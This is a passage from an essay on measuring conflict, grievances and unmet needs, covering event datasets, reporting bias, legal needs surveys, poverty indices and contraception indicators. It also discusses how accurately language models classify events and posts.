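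Muki and Owolabi also report that every model was less likely to apply the label "violence against civilians" when the actor was a state, which they interpret as bias. Their evidence of bias in the trained models is weak. One applied the label to state actors 31 percentage points less often in Nigeria, but it disagreed with ACLED on only 28 of 1,000 events. Half the events involved state actors, so 28 errors could produce a gap of about 6 points at most. The rest of the gap must already have been in ACLED's labels, either because soldiers and police attacked civilians less often or because ACLED's sources reported their attacks less often. The evidence of bias is stronger for Mistral, a general-purpose model. When ACLED had recorded violence against civilians in Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 percentage points more likely to miss it if the state was responsible.

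He and colleagues asked whether models follow the coding rules. They gave four small open models 1,033 examples to sort into 15 categories. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1 score from 46 to 63, while an older system designed for the task scored 82. The researchers then took 312 of the examples and reversed the order of the entries in the rulebook without changing the rules. The models changed 21 percent of their answers, but overall accuracy stayed at about 62 percent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes.

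None of these teams tested the strongest models of 2026, and He and colleagues think larger models may behave differently. Better models will probably make fewer reading mistakes. But people will still have to decide whether 20 deaths make a conflict, and models can't find events in the news that no journalist reported.

### Forecasts

Conflict data can also train models to predict violence. *From Newswire to Nexus* uses UCDP's coded events to label the newswire articles that UCDP's staff had read, and trains a model to forecast from the text how conflict between a given pair of adversaries will develop. UCDP publishes provisional data every month, so such forecasts can be nearly current.

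Forecasts help aid agencies decide where to send food before fighting starts. They are less useful for measuring moral progress, which depends on what happened. But if a researcher had forecast the level of violence before a reform, she could compare her forecast with the violence that followed to get a rough idea of what the reform changed. The comparison depends on the forecast's accuracy, and a model trained on reported violence will miss violence that goes unreported.

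It also needs recent data, which are incomplete. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African data every week for nearly a year to see when events first appeared. At the end of June 2024, ACLED listed 445 events for the week beginning 17 June; by December, it listed 870. A forecaster who took the first figure as final would have thought violence was falling.

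Epidemiologists correct for such delays by "nowcasting", or estimating the complete count from the reports received so far. If first counts usually contained half the events, a forecaster could double them. But Razakason and colleagues found that the delay varies. Events with more deaths enter the data sooner, while events in countries with more restrictive governments and media tend to enter later. Doubling every country's first count would therefore make repressive countries look more peaceful than they are.

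### Conflict that nobody reports

Delays matter less after a year or two, but some events never enter the data. The number of recorded events is the number of actual events multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of events that get recorded. Suppose a country has 1,000 violent events in one decade and journalists report 30 percent of them. In the next decade it has 600 events, but more people own phones and journalists report 60 percent. The count rises by 20 percent, from 300 to 360, although the actual number of events fell by 40 percent.

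This would not matter much if the reporting rate were constant, because researchers could still compare places and years. But Razakason and colleagues review several studies showing that it varies. Davenport and Ball compared three kinds of source on killings in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995. Newspapers concentrated on the cities and under-reported rural violence, which was harder to reach and more likely to be censored. Human rights organisations emphasised events with many deaths. Interviews with witnesses mostly covered rural violence.

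Weidmann checked UCDP's news-based data on events in Afghanistan against the American military's own incident reports. The news was fairly reliable about the number of deaths, but less precise about location in remote and dangerous areas, often naming only a district or province. This comparison gives some reassurance about the events that reach the news, but we learn little from it about events that neither journalists nor soldiers recorded.

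Pierskalla and Hollenbach found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage and suggested that phones helped armed groups organise. Weidmann objected that phones also help witnesses reach journalists, so coverage could raise the number of reported events without raising the number of actual ones. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied that large massacres tend to reach the news with or without phones, and that the pattern remained when they looked only at deadly events and when they assumed that up to 25 percent of events in areas without coverage were missing. Their reply makes it less likely that reporting explains the whole pattern. They also concede that small events are easier to miss where there are no phones, which is a problem for counts that include riots and beatings.

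Language affects coverage too. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* notes that GDELT's coverage leans heavily towards English and misses local-language reporting in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Even two careful collections can share few events. When Anderson and colleagues compared their Colombian events with those of the country's Center for Historical Memory, at most 10 percent of theirs appeared in the Center's data, and at most 20 percent of the Center's appeared in theirs. The overlap would be larger if the two collections covered the same years and the team had kept articles about several attacks. Still, with so little overlap, there are probably many events that neither collection contains.

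### Which conflicts are moral problems?

Even a complete and accurate count would include conflicts that functional views were not designed to explain, because these views are about the difficulties of living together. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused almost two-fifths of the deaths that UCDP recorded in 2025, and most of the people fighting it have never lived with their enemies. In Kitcher's history, early rules protected outsiders only once bands began to trade. A researcher could argue that all of humanity now forms one group whose members owe each other a response, but she would then be taking a moral position to decide what to count.

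For a researcher who follows Copp and wants to judge a country's moral code, the rate of violent deaths is also poor evidence if the country has been invaded. Ukraine would score very badly, though its own rules for living together have little to do with those deaths.

Violence between cartels is also difficult to interpret. Deaths in non-state conflict in 2025 were the lowest since 2013, and the German broadcaster DW reports a particularly notable drop in killings between Mexican cartels. Fewer deaths are good in themselves, but cartels can stop fighting because one of them has won. The winner may then extort money from a town without firing a shot, which makes the town a small version of Buchanan's frightened society. Peaceful protests are misleading in the opposite way, since they add to ACLED's count even when they help people solve a problem.

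The counts also omit much that functional views should include. UCDP covers only organised violence, so it excludes violence in the home. *Political violence in democracies* (2025) argues that scholars have overlooked forms of political violence within democracies, partly because everyone knows that democracies have less of it. Anderson and colleagues found few cases of harassment and other less violent crimes in their data, which they attribute to the press rarely reporting such crimes.

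Domestic violence may be the most important omission. A man who beats his wife is ignoring the wishes of someone he lives with, which is closer to Kitcher's original idea of an altruism failure than most battles are. The violence can go on for years without a riot, a protest or a news report. Researchers have to count it from police and hospital records or, since many victims never go to the police or a hospital, by asking people directly.

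## Can grievances be found before they become open conflict?

Most people who suffer a wrong never riot, go on strike or appear in the news, but their troubles still count on Kitcher's and Roth's views. Looking for grievances early is also practical, since an employer can usually settle a wage dispute more easily before a strike than during one. Some philosophers think that resentment leads people to start questioning their rules.

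People can be worse off without believing they have been wronged, and they can believe it without saying so. Suppose a hotel pays its female cleaners less than its male cleaners for the same work. The women are worse off from their first day, but they have no grievance until they find out. Some may not have one even then, because they think men ought to earn more. Many who do feel wronged will keep quiet because they need the job. An auditor could find the pay gap in the payroll and an interviewer might find the grievance, but the hotel's complaints file could be empty.

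People can also feel wronged when nobody has wronged them. A slaveholder whose neighbours refused to return a runaway sincerely believed that they had cheated him of his property. A count of grievances measures what people believe about their treatment, so it would include his along with justified ones.

### Deprivation and exclusion

The American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr tried to explain why feeling wronged does not depend only on how badly off people are. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), he traced political violence to relative deprivation, a gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. A worker who earns 80 and feels entitled to 100 has a gap of 20. If her pay rises to 90 but she learns that others in her trade earn 130 and feels entitled to the same, her gap doubles to 40 even though she earns more than before.

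Alexis de Tocqueville similarly noticed in his work on the French Revolution that frustration can grow faster as conditions improve. Fuerstein's account of the women's movement fits the same pattern. A rise in grievances may therefore mean either that people are being treated worse or that they have stopped putting up with bad treatment. Relative deprivation is a little broader than grievance, since a farmer who loses his harvest to hail may feel deprived without blaming anyone.

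Researchers who study civil war often record how governments treat people rather than what people believe. The Ethnic Power Relations data list the politically relevant ethnic groups in every country and classify each group's access to executive power, year by year, from 1946 onwards. The 2019 version covers more than 800 groups. The scale runs from groups whose leaders hold all the executive power to groups that the state openly discriminates against. Some groups in between have no share of power but face no open discrimination by the state.

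A researcher can use these categories to calculate what share of a population belongs to excluded groups. Suppose one group with 60 percent of the population runs the government, another with 25 percent has no power, and a third with 15 percent faces open discrimination. The excluded share is then 40 percent. If the government repeals its discriminatory laws but still shares no power, the figure stays at 40 percent, and the researcher would have to look at the separate categories to see the change.

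People do not have to complain to be included in these data, which is a great advantage. But the data record a likely cause of grievances, not the grievances themselves. Political scientists plausibly expect groups that face open discrimination to feel more wronged than groups that merely lack power, but a group's coded status does not show how its members feel. The data also leave out people who share a disadvantage without sharing an ethnicity, such as women or the poor.

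Measures of exclusion can also disagree. *Ethnic dominance and exclusion* (2022) compares the common ones and finds that the measures from Ethnic Power Relations and Varieties of Democracy, a project that rates political systems, resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Exclusion data can also be old. The CCVI, an index of climate and conflict risks, is updated quarterly but still uses figures on excluded groups from the end of 2021.

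Whether grievances lead to war is a separate question. Scholars of civil war have long debated how much rebels act on grievance and how much on "greed", meaning a calculation that they will gain from rebellion. Most accept that both play some part. The answer matters a lot for forecasting but less for a functional view, which holds that an excluded group has a problem even if it never takes up arms.

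### Asking people about their disputes

The most direct way to find grievances is to ask people about them. Legal needs surveys cover what researchers call justiciable problems, which raise a legal issue whether or not the people who have them realise it or ever speak to a lawyer. A tenant whose landlord won't fix the heating has a justiciable problem even if she thinks of it as bad luck.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out how such an interview can go in *Model Questions, Model Structure and Short-Form Illustrative Questionnaire*. The interviewer reads out a list of everyday problems and asks which ones the respondent has personally had in the past two years. The respondent rates how serious a problem was from 1 to 10, after hearing examples of a 2 and an 8. She says whether it made her ill, cost her a job or forced her to move. The interviewer then asks where she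 got information or advice, whether she talked to the other side or went to court, and whether and how the problem ended. If she got no advice, the interviewer may ask why.

This is fairly close to what Roth's view requires, because it covers the problem, how serious it was and what people did about it. But each respondent describes a dispute only from her own side, and some losses do not fit the list. The teenagers who lost their youth club might report nothing, since a place to meet has little to do with rent, wages or faulty goods.

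Small changes in a survey's wording can greatly affect how many people report problems. In an experiment described in the OECD's *Framework for Conducting Legal Needs Surveys*, researchers introduced the same survey to one group as being about "problems or disputes" and to another as being about "legal problems or disputes". In the first group, 62.6 percent reported at least one problem, compared with 50.8 percent in the second. Another experiment found that asking only about problems that were "difficult to solve" can reduce reporting by around 30 percent. That wording is also a poor way to exclude trivial problems, because a serious problem may be easy to solve for someone with a good lawyer. The OECD recommends asking about all problems and then using ratings of their seriousness to decide which ones to follow up.

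Recent surveys have found that legal problems are very common. *Minister Jim O'Callaghan notes the early findings* (Government of Ireland, 2025) reported preliminary results from an online survey of about 2,400 people, 80 percent of whom had had at least one justice problem in two years. The UK Government's *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023* found that 44 percent of adults in England and Wales had had a civil problem in the previous 18 months, 19 percent an administrative problem and 2 percent a family problem. *Justice Needs in Tunisia* (2025), by HiiL, a justice research institute in The Hague, found that about 58 percent of people had had at least one legal problem over three years.

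The surveys don't show that the Irish treat each other worse than Tunisians do. They used different periods and methods, and the most common Irish problems concerned products (45 percent) and services (40 percent), which only people who buy things can have. The differences within Ireland are more informative but still hard to interpret. Among people with disabilities, 88 percent reported a problem, which probably reflects real difficulties. People with more education also reported problems slightly more often than average, at 83 percent. They may have more disputes, or they may be quicker to recognize that they need not accept bad treatment. People who have lowered their expectations to fit poor circumstances may report few problems.

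The United Nations has turned part of this method into an official indicator. Its Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030, include equal access to justice, and indicator 16.3.3 measures how many people with a dispute got a third party involved. UNDP's *Manual to Support National Data Collection on SDG Indicator 16.3.3* (2023), from the UN Development Programme, gives the formula:

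*indicator = 100 × people who used a dispute resolution mechanism ÷ (people with a dispute − people who chose not to use one)*

The mechanism can be a court, the police or a government office, but also a religious leader or village elder. The formula excludes people who stayed away only because they thought the problem was unimportant, expected to solve it easily themselves, had caused it, or left it to the other side. It includes people who also mention an obstacle, such as cost or fear.

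Suppose that 1,000 people in a survey have had a dispute, 400 of them took it to someone, and 200 chose not to. The indicator leaves out those 200, so it is 400 ÷ 800, or 50 percent. Now suppose that 150 people who would have said that going to court was too expensive give up on the idea, and instead tell the interviewer that the problem was not important enough. The indicator rises to 400 ÷ 650, or about 62 percent, although nobody has received any more help. Leaving out people who need no help is reasonable, but the formula does not separate them from people who have given up.

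The indicator also measures whether people have access to a dispute resolution mechanism, not whether their disputes are resolved. A woman who tells a village elder that her husband beats her counts as having used a mechanism, even if the elder sends her home. The questionnaire includes a separate question about whether the problem persists after everyone has given up on it, but the indicator doesn't include the answer. A researcher who follows Roth would probably learn more from that question than from the indicator.

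International data is still limited. The manual counts more than 60 national legal needs surveys in over 30 countries across 25 years, but UNDP notes that most countries still do not run suitable surveys routinely. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which covers submissions up to the end of April, contains no findings in its entry for indicator 16.3.3.

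### Complaints and faults

Surveys are expensive, and a national sample contains too few people to show what is happening on a particular street. Complaint records are cheap, detailed and available every day. But the reporting rate varies, which is also a weakness of news reports of violence.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 faults in a year, such as broken street lights, and each fault is reported at most once. Residents report 60 percent of the faults in North and 20 percent in South. The next year, South reduces its faults to 800 and introduces an app that makes reporting easier, which raises its reporting rate to 50 percent.

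| | Faults | Reporting rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 60 percent | 600 |
| South, first year | 1,000 | 20 percent | 200 |
| South, second year | 800 | 50 percent | 400 |

Going by complaints, South seems to have a third as many faults as North in the first year, although both have the same number. In the second year, South's complaints double while its faults fall by a fifth. A program that treated complaints as problems would rate South as much worse than before, and might recommend removing the app.

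If the researcher knows the reporting rates, she can correct the figures by dividing each year's complaints by that year's rate. For South this gives 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 faults in the first year and 400 ÷ 0.5 = 800 in the second. She could estimate the rates by asking a sample of residents whether they had come across a fault and whether they had reported it, but she would need a large sample. If only 100 of them had come across a fault, an estimate of 50 percent could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. The true number of faults in the second year could then be anywhere from 667 to 1,000, and she could not tell whether South had improved.

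Reporting rates differ a lot between crimes. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2025 Goal 16* (2025), the median share of victims who report the crime to the authorities is 45 percent for robbery, 35 percent for physical assault and 15 percent for sexual assault. Each median comes from a different set of countries, so the comparison is rough. At those rates, a place with equal numbers of robbery and sexual assault victims would have three times as many reports of robbery as of sexual assault.

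Technology can change complaint rates quickly. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) presents a chatbot that explains consumer law to people in India and helps them write complaint letters. India's National Consumer Helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in 2023–24. If chatbots like this one become popular, that number may rise even if shops treat their customers better.

### Estimating what people don't report

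Reporting rates are hard to estimate without a survey, because nobody has a list of the faults that went unreported. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports instead. If a fallen branch in one neighbourhood attracts five reports in a week and a similar branch elsewhere attracts one, people in the first neighbourhood are probably quicker to report faults.

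Their method starts when somebody first reports a fault, which shows that it exists. They then count any further reports until the city inspects the fault or starts work on it, or until a fixed period has passed. They leave out the first report because a fault enters the data only if it has one, so including it would make people look too eager to report. In the simplest version, the reporting rate is

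*λ = further reports ÷ days of waiting for them*

and the average time between a fault's appearance and its first report is 1/λ. For example, if three branches lie there for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and attract 2, 1 and 3 further reports, then λ = 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1 reports a day, and the average delay is 10 days. The method assumes that reports about a fault arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Liu and her colleagues can't observe when a fault first appeared, and with this method they don't have to.

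They applied a more complex version to 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average reporting delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. When the roots of a tree in fair condition damaged pavements or sewers, the estimated delays were 111 and 221 days. Differences between smaller areas were larger, with reporting rates in downtown Manhattan about three times those in Queens. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, even for faults of the same kind and seriousness. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago gave broadly similar results, though some demographic patterns differed.

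Counting faults would not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with the number of reported incidents per tree in each area and found a slight negative relationship. Someone who assumed that trees cause problems equally often everywhere, and so concluded that areas with few reported incidents were slow to report, would have misjudged many neighbourhoods.

These estimates measure how fast people report faults. To work out what share of faults they report, a researcher also has to know how long a fault lasts. If it lasts *T* days and the average reporting delay is *d* days, the simple model implies that the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−T/d). For root damage that lasts 100 days, this gives about 59 percent in Manhattan and 36 percent in Queens. If the damage lasts a year, the figures are 96 and 81 percent. The gap between the boroughs therefore depends on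 how long the city leaves the damage unrepaired.

The method is much less useful for most grievances. It works for a fallen tree because many strangers walk past and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. The same is true of unpaid wages and domestic violence, since there may be only one person who could complain.

### Reading petitions and posts

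People also describe grievances in petitions, letters and social media posts. A researcher could use a language model to extract from each text who is complaining, about what, whom they blame and what they want done. She would then combine texts about the same wrong so that each wrong is counted once, much as she would with news reports of violence. Petitions are useful for this because they usually name a wrong and a remedy, whereas a social media post can be ambiguous, such as a photo of a bus stop captioned "typical!"

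The closest accuracy figures come from research on attitudes to health. This task is in some ways easier than finding grievances, because the model only has to identify which side a post is on. *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, by then an old model, on posts about heated tobacco products. The model agreed with human coders on 61 percent of long posts and 57 percent of short ones. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) compared several models on Facebook and Twitter messages. For messages about vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, accuracy was between 83 and 98 percent, except that Gemini correctly classified only about 70 percent of the messages supporting health. Accuracy was generally lower for heated tobacco, from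 69 to 93 percent.

If grievances are rare, even a model with 90 percent accuracy can give a misleading picture of how many there are and how much that number changes. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts express a grievance, and that a model classifies 90 percent of posts of each kind correctly. It finds 450 of the real grievances but also labels 950 other posts as grievances, for a total of 1,400, almost three times the true number. If the true number then doubles to 1,000, the model's total rises by only 29 percent, to 1,800.

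She can correct for this if people check a sample of the model's answers by hand. With the error rates above, the true share of grievances is

*(share the model labels as grievances − 0.1) ÷ 0.8*

so 14 percent becomes 5 percent, and 18 percent becomes 10 percent. But this works only if the error rates are the same for everyone. Gemini's difficulty with one side of the vaccination debate suggests that they may not be, and a model that understands tenants less well than landlords would need a separate correction for each. The wording of a text can matter as well. Muki and Owolabi's tests in 2026, in which a few added words changed how models labelled violent events, should worry anyone who wants to compare a petition by a law firm with one by a group of farmworkers.

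Better models will probably reduce these errors, and they could also help correct complaint records. Liu and colleagues' method requires knowing which reports concern the same fault, and many cities don't publish that information. A language model could match a complaint about "the big elm outside the school" with another about a dangerous tree on the same street. It couldn't detect the hotel cleaners' grievances, because they have written nothing down.

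## What is an unmet need, and how are unmet needs counted?

People can lack what they need without fighting, complaining or even noticing. A child who gets too little iron may just seem tired to her parents, but a blood test would reveal the deficiency. Counts of unmet need can therefore include people whom counts of conflict and grievance miss. The drawback is that somebody else has to decide what those people need.

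### Needs and wants

In "Claims of Need" (1985), the British philosopher David Wiggins gave an influential account of how needs differ from wants. He pointed out that the word "need" has two uses. A burglar needs a crowbar to open a window, but only because he wants to get in, and nobody owes him one. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin whatever her plans are, because going without it will seriously harm her. Wiggins was mainly interested in the second use. Roughly, he held that a person needs something if she will be harmed without it in every outcome that is both realistic and acceptable in the time available.

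Whether someone needs a thing depends heavily on the period considered. Someone who lives in a village without buses and works in town may need a car this month, but she may not need one over ten years, because the council could start a bus service.

Wanting something depends on how a person thinks about it, while needing it depends on what it does for her. Someone who has never heard of insulin can't want it but may still need it. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and come to no harm without one. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of needs in blood tests, school registers and water samples as well as in what people say.

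Wiggins's definition still requires value judgments, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm and which ways of avoiding it are acceptable. For example, a remote village would not need a well if everyone moved to the city, so a researcher who records an unmet need for water there is assuming, reasonably, that nobody should have to move. Wiggins accepted that ideas of harm vary between cultures and are open to dispute.

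In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to define harm in a way that people with different values could accept. They define serious harm as a lasting inability to take part in one's society. Whatever people want to do with their lives, they need physical health and autonomy to act. Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" to mean the ability to make informed choices about what to do, which requires a reasonably sound mind, some understanding of one's surroundings, and real opportunities.

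Doyal and Gough hold that these two needs are universal but that people can meet them in different ways. Rice and potatoes, for example, both prevent hunger. They place eleven intermediate needs between the universal needs and the local ways of meeting them. These include nutritious food and clean water, adequate housing, health care, security in childhood, basic education, and safe birth control and childbearing. The intermediate needs are the most useful for measurement. Counting bowls of rice would underestimate how well people eat in Peru, and autonomy is hard to measure directly, but a researcher can find out in any country whether people get enough calories and protein.

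Critics object that a list of needs depends on an idea of a decent life. A monk may regard fasting as part of a good life. A father may think his daughter doesn't need school because he believes a decent life for a woman means running a household. Autonomy in particular can look like a liberal ideal that Doyal and Gough have relabelled as a need.

They reply that people need health and autonomy to pursue any idea of a decent life, including one that gives autonomy little value. The monk has to be well enough to pray and has to understand his order's teachings to follow them, and someone who thinks autonomy is overrated needs some autonomy to argue for that view.

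This reply works well for severe deprivation, because nobody can pursue much of anything while dying of cholera. It works less well for deciding how much health and autonomy people need. The monk can manage without algebra, and the father could say that his daughter learns everything she needs at home. Doyal and Gough answer that people should have enough autonomy to question the rules of their own culture, and they take the best results any society has achieved as their standard. Many people would choose a lower standard. A researcher counting unmet needs has to set a threshold for each need, so she has to take a side in this dispute even if everybody accepts her list.

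### From deprivations to one number

After choosing which needs to measure and a threshold for each, a researcher still has to combine the results, because the same person may lack clean water, schooling and a decent diet. The most widely used method comes from the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who published it in 2011.

The researcher first gives each need a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. For each person, she adds up the weights of the needs that the person lacks, which gives a deprivation score between 0 and 1. Then she chooses a poverty cut-off, the score at which a person counts as poor. She can now calculate two figures. *H* is the share of people who are poor, and *A* is the average deprivation score of the poor. The overall measure is

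*M0 = H × A*

For example, suppose ten people each have four needs, and each need has a weight of 0.25. Four people have no unmet needs, three have one, two have two, and one has three.

| People | Needs each one lacks | Deprivation score | Poor if the cut-off is one need? | Poor if the cut-off is two needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
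| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |

If one unmet need is enough to make someone poor, six of the ten people are poor and *H* is 0.6. Together they have 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 10 unmet needs out of a possible 6 × 4 = 24, so *A* is 10/24, or about 0.42. *M0* is then 0.6 × 10/24 = 0.25.

If a person has to lack at least two needs to count as poor, only three people are poor and *H* is 0.3. Together they lack 7 needs out of a possible 12, so *A* is 7/12, or about 0.58, and *M0* is 0.3 × 7/12 = 0.175. Everyone lacks the same needs as before, but raising the cut-off has reduced measured poverty by 30 percent because the three people who lack only one need no longer count.

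A higher cut-off can still be sensible. Someone who lacks a single item may have chosen to do without it, or the interviewer may have made a mistake, but someone who lacks several is very likely to be in trouble. However, the cut-off determines whose needs are counted, and choosing it requires a judgement that can't be reduced to a calculation.

*M0* has a clear advantage over *H* alone because it rises when a poor person gains another unmet need. Suppose the cut-off is two and one of the people with two unmet needs gains a third. *H* stays at 0.3, since she was already poor, but *M0* rises from 0.175 to 0.2. *A* alone would be even more misleading than *H*. If both people with two unmet needs escape poverty, *A* rises from 0.58 to 0.75, because only the worst-off person remains poor, while *M0* falls from 0.175 to 0.075.

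The cut-off also gives *M0* a weakness. Suppose the government can afford to meet one more need for one person. If it helps the person who lacks three, she is still poor, and *M0* falls from 0.175 to 0.15. If it helps someone who lacks two, that person stops being poor, her remaining deprivation is no longer counted, and *M0* falls to 0.125. The government would therefore improve its score more by helping the person who was better off. With a cut-off of one, both choices would reduce *M0* by the same amount.

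The best-known application is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative publish every year. Its ten indicators are grouped into health, education and living standards, and each group has a weight of 1/3. Health and education have two indicators each, weighted 1/6, while living standards have six, weighted 1/18. A person counts as poor if the weights of the indicators on which she is deprived add up to at least 1/3. Someone in a household with an undernourished member and a child out of school therefore counts as poor (1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3). Someone who has no electricity, clean water or toilet, lives on a dirt floor and cooks with dung does not count as poor if she lacks nothing else on the list, because 5/18 is less than 1/3.

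The index also treats the members of a household alike. A household counts as deprived on one of the two education indicators if a school-aged child is out of school, and on the other only if nobody in it has completed six years of schooling. A couple in which the husband finished school and the wife never went therefore has the same score as one in which both finished, if their lives are otherwise alike. On Kitcher's view this is a serious omission, because people can fail to respond to each other's needs within a family as well as between families.

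### Did poverty rise in 2026?

The 2026 update of the index covers 108 developing countries with 6.3 billion people. *Indicele global al sărăciei, în creștere pentru prima dată din 2010*, published by cursdeguvernare.ro, reports an *H* of 18.9 percent, or about 1.2 billion people. That is 51.5 million more people than in the previous update on a like-for-like basis, and the first increase since the index began in 2010. Of the poor, 83 percent live in rural areas and more than half are children.

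Afghanistan's figures show how *H* and *A* combine. Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* gives UDNP's estimates for the country, which rely on a household survey from 2022–2023. They put 64.9 percent of people in poverty, with an average deprivation score of 55.5 percent, so *M0* is 0.649 × 0.555, or about 0.36. Because *M0* is a sum of deprivations, a researcher can divide it by need. Education accounts for 42.5 percent of the Afghan total, living standards for 33.4 percent and health for 24.1 percent. A government could use this breakdown to decide where to start, although the shares partly reflect the weights.

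The global increase is hard to interpret because 95 of the 108 countries had no new survey, according to dpa-AFX's *Number Of People Living In Poverty Has Risen To 1.2 Bln*. For those countries, statisticians assumed that the share of poor people had stayed the same and multiplied it by a larger population, which added nearly 16 million poor people to the count. Most of the remaining increase presumably came from the 13 countries with new surveys.

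The share of poor people can also fall while their number rises, as happened in Angola and Zambia. If the share in a country falls from 40 to 38 percent while its population grows from 20 million to 22 million, the number of poor people rises from 8 million to 8.36 million. Whether this is progress depends on the question. The share is probably the better guide to how well a society's rules and practices work, since population growth is not in itself a failure to respond to anyone's needs, but an aid agency needs the number to know how many people it has to feed.

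The longer trend is more encouraging. Khaama Press reports that 33 of the 89 countries with comparable data halved their MPI in less than 15 years. The remaining poverty is very concentrated. The Committee for Development Policy's *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (2026) uses the 2025 edition and finds that 49.7 percent of people in the least developed countries are poor, compared with 11.4 percent in the other countries the index covers.

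### Needing contraception without wanting it

Researchers measure "unmet need" for contraception by counting women who do not want a child in the next two years and are not using a contraceptive method. They do not ask the women whether they need or want contraception. The demographer Charles Westoff introduced the term in 1978 for women whose behaviour did not seem to match their wishes. The measure later became an indicator for the Millennium Development Goals, and a closely related measure is part of the Sustainable Development Goals.

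Senderowicz and Maloney (2022), in *Supply-Side Versus Demand-Side Unmet Need*, argue that many people misread the measure by assuming that these women want contraception and can't get it. In 2012, for example, the UN's population agency referred to 222 million women who "would use family planning but currently lack access to it". A woman can count as having an unmet need if she rarely has sex, if she tried the pill and disliked the side effects, or if she objects to contraception on principle. Senderowicz and Maloney cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who compared this to attributing an unmet need for pork to Jews. A woman can also count if she told the interviewer she was unsure whether she wanted a child soon, because the standard method groups "unsure" with "no".

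One study tried to separate women who lack access to contraception from women who do not want to use it, using surveys from seven African countries that asked women why they were not using a method. On a strict definition, a woman lacked access if she mentioned cost, distance, not knowing where to get a method, or having no method available. A moderate definition added obstacles such as a husband's opposition, and a broad one added fear of side effects and inconvenience. An average of 17.7 percent of women had an unmet need in the usual sense, but only 2.6 percent had one because they lacked access on the moderate definition.

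Those figures call for caution because Karra (2024), in *Supply-Side Versus Demand-Side Unmet Need*, a comment on the paper, repeated the analysis and found errors in the calculations. He calculated that between 37 and 75 percent of the women with an unmet need, depending on the country, gave at least one reason that fell under the broad definition of lacking access. Between 52 and 87 percent gave a reason that suggested they did not want contraception, and some women gave both kinds. In Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya, access reasons were the more common of the two. Muttarak and Wilde (2024), in *Senderowicz and Maloney (2022)*, record that the journal published a rejoinder and an erratum with his comment.

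Karra's other objection matters more for measuring needs in general. He doubts that a single interview can separate the two groups, because what people say they want depends on what they can get. A woman who can't afford contraception may say she isn't interested because she is embarrassed to admit she can't afford it. If she has never been able to get it, she may not know whether she would want it.

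He tested this with a trial in Malawi that offered women free transport to a good clinic and free contraception for two years. At the start, 82 percent of the women with an unmet need gave a reason that suggested they did not want contraception, and fewer than 6 percent mentioned access. But when researchers interviewed women from the first group who had received the offer, 84 percent were using contraception after one year and 70.5 percent after two.

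This is good evidence that the women's reasons were not fixed preferences, but weaker evidence that access had been the real obstacle. Karra's percentages cover only women who received the offer, so they don't show how many would have started using contraception anyway. Many probably would have, since the most common reason for not using it at the start was that their periods had not returned after a birth, and the next most common was that they were not having sex. When Karra left out women who were breastfeeding or whose periods had not returned, the share using contraception after a year was higher, at 87 percent. That makes recovery from childbirth a less likely explanation, but a comparison with similar women who received no offer would be more convincing. The researchers also lost touch with 29 of the 190 women during the first year. If none of those 29 had started using contraception,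 the one-year figure for the whole group would be 71 percent instead of 84.

The dispute comes from two reasonable ideas that conflict. On Wiggins's account, a person can need something she does not want, so it makes sense to look beyond what women say. But a woman who has weighed the side effects against the risk of pregnancy and decided against contraception is exercising the autonomy that Doyal and Gough count as a basic need. A researcher who records her as having an unmet need overrules her decision. If the researcher instead counts only women who say they want contraception, she will leave out women with adaptive preferences, meaning those who have stopped wanting contraception because they could never get it.

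The indicator can also miss needs. *Unmet need and intention to use as predictors of adoption of contraception* notes that women who use contraception have no unmet need by definition, even if they dislike their method. For example, a woman who gets frequent headaches from her injection, and would switch if the clinic offered anything else, is counted as having no unmet need.

Speizer, Sully and colleagues (2025) review the alternatives in *The State of Person‐Centered Measurement for Family Planning Need and Use* and favour measures that ask people both what they want and whether they can get it. Asking both would separate the woman with the headaches from one who is content, and the woman who has decided against contraception from one who can't afford it. It would not settle Karra's case of the woman who can't tell what she would want. For her, the best evidence is probably what she does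 once she can get contraception and is free to refuse it.

### A line that moved

Counts of people who have too little money also depend on a definition, even though money seems easier to measure than autonomy. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the threshold for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. The Bank states these amounts in "international dollars", which adjust for price differences so that three of them buy roughly the same amount in Malawi as in the United States.

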